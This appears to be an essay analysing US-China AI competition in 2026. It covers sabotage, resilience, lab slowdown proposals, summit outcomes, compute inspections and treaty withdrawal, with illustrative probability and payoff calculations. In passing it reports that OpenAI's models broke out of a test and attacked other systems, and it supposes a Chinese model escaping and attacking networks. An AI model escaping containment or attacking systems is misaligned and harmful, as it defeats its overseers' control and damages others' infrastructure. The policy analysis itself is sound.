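Sabotage is also hard to limit to a single attack. Engineers keep backup copies of a model during training, so a cyberattack might delay them by only days. A physical attack would do more damage, but it would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state. Even the threat of sabotage encourages the target to hide and scatter its chips, as Iran did with its enrichment plants, which makes later observations harder to interpret.

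### Building resilience

In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an approach that depends much less on the rival's intentions. They consider an all-out race dangerous for the United States and want the country to prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI over winning. Under their approach, it would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-improving military AI.

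The name recalls the Cold War idea that a country able to survive a nuclear attack and still retaliate doesn't have to launch its missiles at the first warning, and that its enemy gains less by striking first. Similarly, a country that could withstand a rival's AGI for a while would have less reason to panic when the rival builds a new data centre. In Tan's preemption model, a state has less reason to rush if it would keep a larger share after coming second, and resilience is one way to increase that share.

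Resilience can't help much if AI is as decisive as the pessimists fear. In an intelligence explosion, attacks might improve so quickly that defences become outdated within a month, and nobody knows how much resilience would be enough. Resilience also conflicts with sabotage, because mutual sabotage deters only while both sides' data centres remain vulnerable. If China saw the United States protecting its laboratories from attack, it might conclude that the Americans wanted to race without the risk of being sabotaged.

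Still, of the three, resilience loses the least value when analysts are wrong about China, because secure networks and power grids are also useful against criminals and escaped AI systems.

### How long a leader could slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that they are asking for the ability to slow down and aren't yet asking anyone to do so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described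 the obstacle, which is that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives two reasons for slowing down now: AI has begun to speed up the building of better AI, and OpenAI's models broke out of a test that summer and attacked other systems. He proposes first putting outside evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and then seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

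Getting that time without losing the lead is difficult. If American laboratories worked at half speed while Chinese ones kept their pace, the Americans would need two years to delay a given level of capability by one year, and they would lose a year of their lead. On the better tests, that lead was only about four to nine months in 2026.

That is too pessimistic in one respect, because a follower learns from the leader and has less to learn when the leader slows. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, or 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. The more chips a follower has in reserve, the less time the leader can safely stop, even if the follower never uses them, because the leader has to plan for the possibility that it will.

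This helps explain why Amodei combines a slowdown with tighter chip controls. In the same essay, he asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to stop smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to restrain China.

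A leader doesn't have to fix the length of its slowdown in advance, because it still has its chips and staff and can speed up again if the follower sprints. In Gan's model, if American laboratories noticed a Chinese sprint within two months and needed another month to resume, they would still be ahead, even if China had equal computing power. Good information about China could therefore make a longer slowdown safe.

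### How Beijing reads an American slowdown

A leader that slows down but keeps its chips becomes a hedger too, and Beijing has to guess whether the slowdown is real. Suppose Chinese analysts think it 30 percent likely that American laboratories have really slowed, and then six months pass without a major new model. The analysts would have put the probability of such a gap at 90 percent if the slowdown were real, and at 60 percent if the companies had kept racing but stopped releasing their best models. Their estimate that the slowdown is real would rise to 39 percent, the same figure that American analysts reached after seeing the data centre.

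American conduct gave China little reason to be more trusting at the outset. Amodei's September essay, quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), called the prospect of China leading in AI a "grave danger" to America and other countries. According to Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), President Trump told reporters who asked about slowing down that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium.

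China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a *Global Times* report, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicts that no American company will really slow down, saying "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." *Global Times* chooses experts who support the government's line, but Ma's suspicion is reasonable. American companies can keep building data centres during a slowdown, so they could come out of it with a greater capacity to sprint.

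Beijing has rejected US calls to slow AI development while publicly warning of AI's risks. On the weekend Amodei's essay came out, China's minister of state security published an essay listing six main risks from AI (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, attributes the refusal mostly to geopolitics. Singer thinks China's position may change as its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

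*China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". Gao wants rules that make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. A government could take that position whether it was racing to AGI, hedging, or interested only in adoption.

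### What the 2026 summits settled

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington on 25 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to the White House. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes the outcome more modestly, as a continuing dialogue and a discussion of how to notify each other of incidents. The US trade representative said there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

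Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails and talked about superintelligence without going into what it means. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, and new American limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the meeting. The two leaders also remained far apart on rules, as shown by the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global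 AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

If a Chinese model escaped and attacked American networks, Beijing could use an incident channel to say quickly that it was an accident, which could prevent a dangerous misreading. The channel would do little to help either government detect a sprint, because neither has to report a new data centre or a large training run. The reported agreements also do not limit computing power, set a pace for development or provide for inspections. Without a shared definition of superintelligence, the two governments would also struggle to agree on when such limits should apply.

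### What inspectors could see

Inspectors could learn a good deal about what a data centre is doing now by counting its chips, checking whether the network between them suits large training runs, and looking at patterns of use. A big training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, whereas customer demand rises and falls during the day.

Inspections could distinguish a racer from a hedger. Suppose inspectors found the new Chinese data centre serving ordinary customers. If the chance of this finding were 90 percent for a hedger and 20 percent for a racer doing its secret work elsewhere, the American estimate of a secret race would fall from 39 percent to 12.5 percent.

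Inspection would be much worse at distinguishing a hedger from a state that only wanted to adopt AI, because both could honestly show inspectors the same chips serving the same customers. A ministry might keep its plan to reassign those chips secret, and counting equipment would not reveal how skilled the researchers were. Inspectors might also mistake AI agents doing secret research for ordinary business use unless they could check who the customers were.

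Inspectors would have to come often. If they came every 91 days, a 48-day run started at a random time would escape inspection about 47 percent of the time, and a cheater who knew the dates could avoid every visit. Colossus 2 could do the same amount of computing in about three and a half days, so American sites would need almost continuous monitoring. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. Both governments would also worry that inspectors might steal model weights or learn where to aim an attack.

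### What happens if one side leaves

A state can also obey an agreement until the day it leaves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006, so other countries had more than three years to respond, though they didn't prevent the test. An AI agreement with the same notice period would give much less warning. China could complete the 48-day run at Horinger before its withdrawal took effect, although it would still have to prepare and test the model.

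An agreement could give more warning by slowing a restart, for instance by requiring members to spread their chips over many sites or remove the fast links between them. But a slower restart would take away much of a hedger's option to sprint. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

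The invented example gives a rough idea of how much trust such a deal would require. Suppose the deal prevents any decisive contest if it holds, but the odds of one return to even if the United States breaks it. Giving up its capacity to sprint would then be worth 50 to China if the deal held and −75 if it failed. Hedging without a deal is worth 30, so China should sign only if it is at least 84 percent sure that the United States will keep its word.

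If China could keep its capacity to sprint, the deal would be worth 35 to it if the deal held and 30 if it failed, provided China noticed the breach in time. China would then lose nothing by signing, and the same reasoning applies to an American government that wanted to keep its laboratories ready. Each side's ability to restart would also discourage the other from cheating, as long as each could detect a breach within weeks. If detection took as long as a training run, that ability would instead give both sides a reason to leave first.
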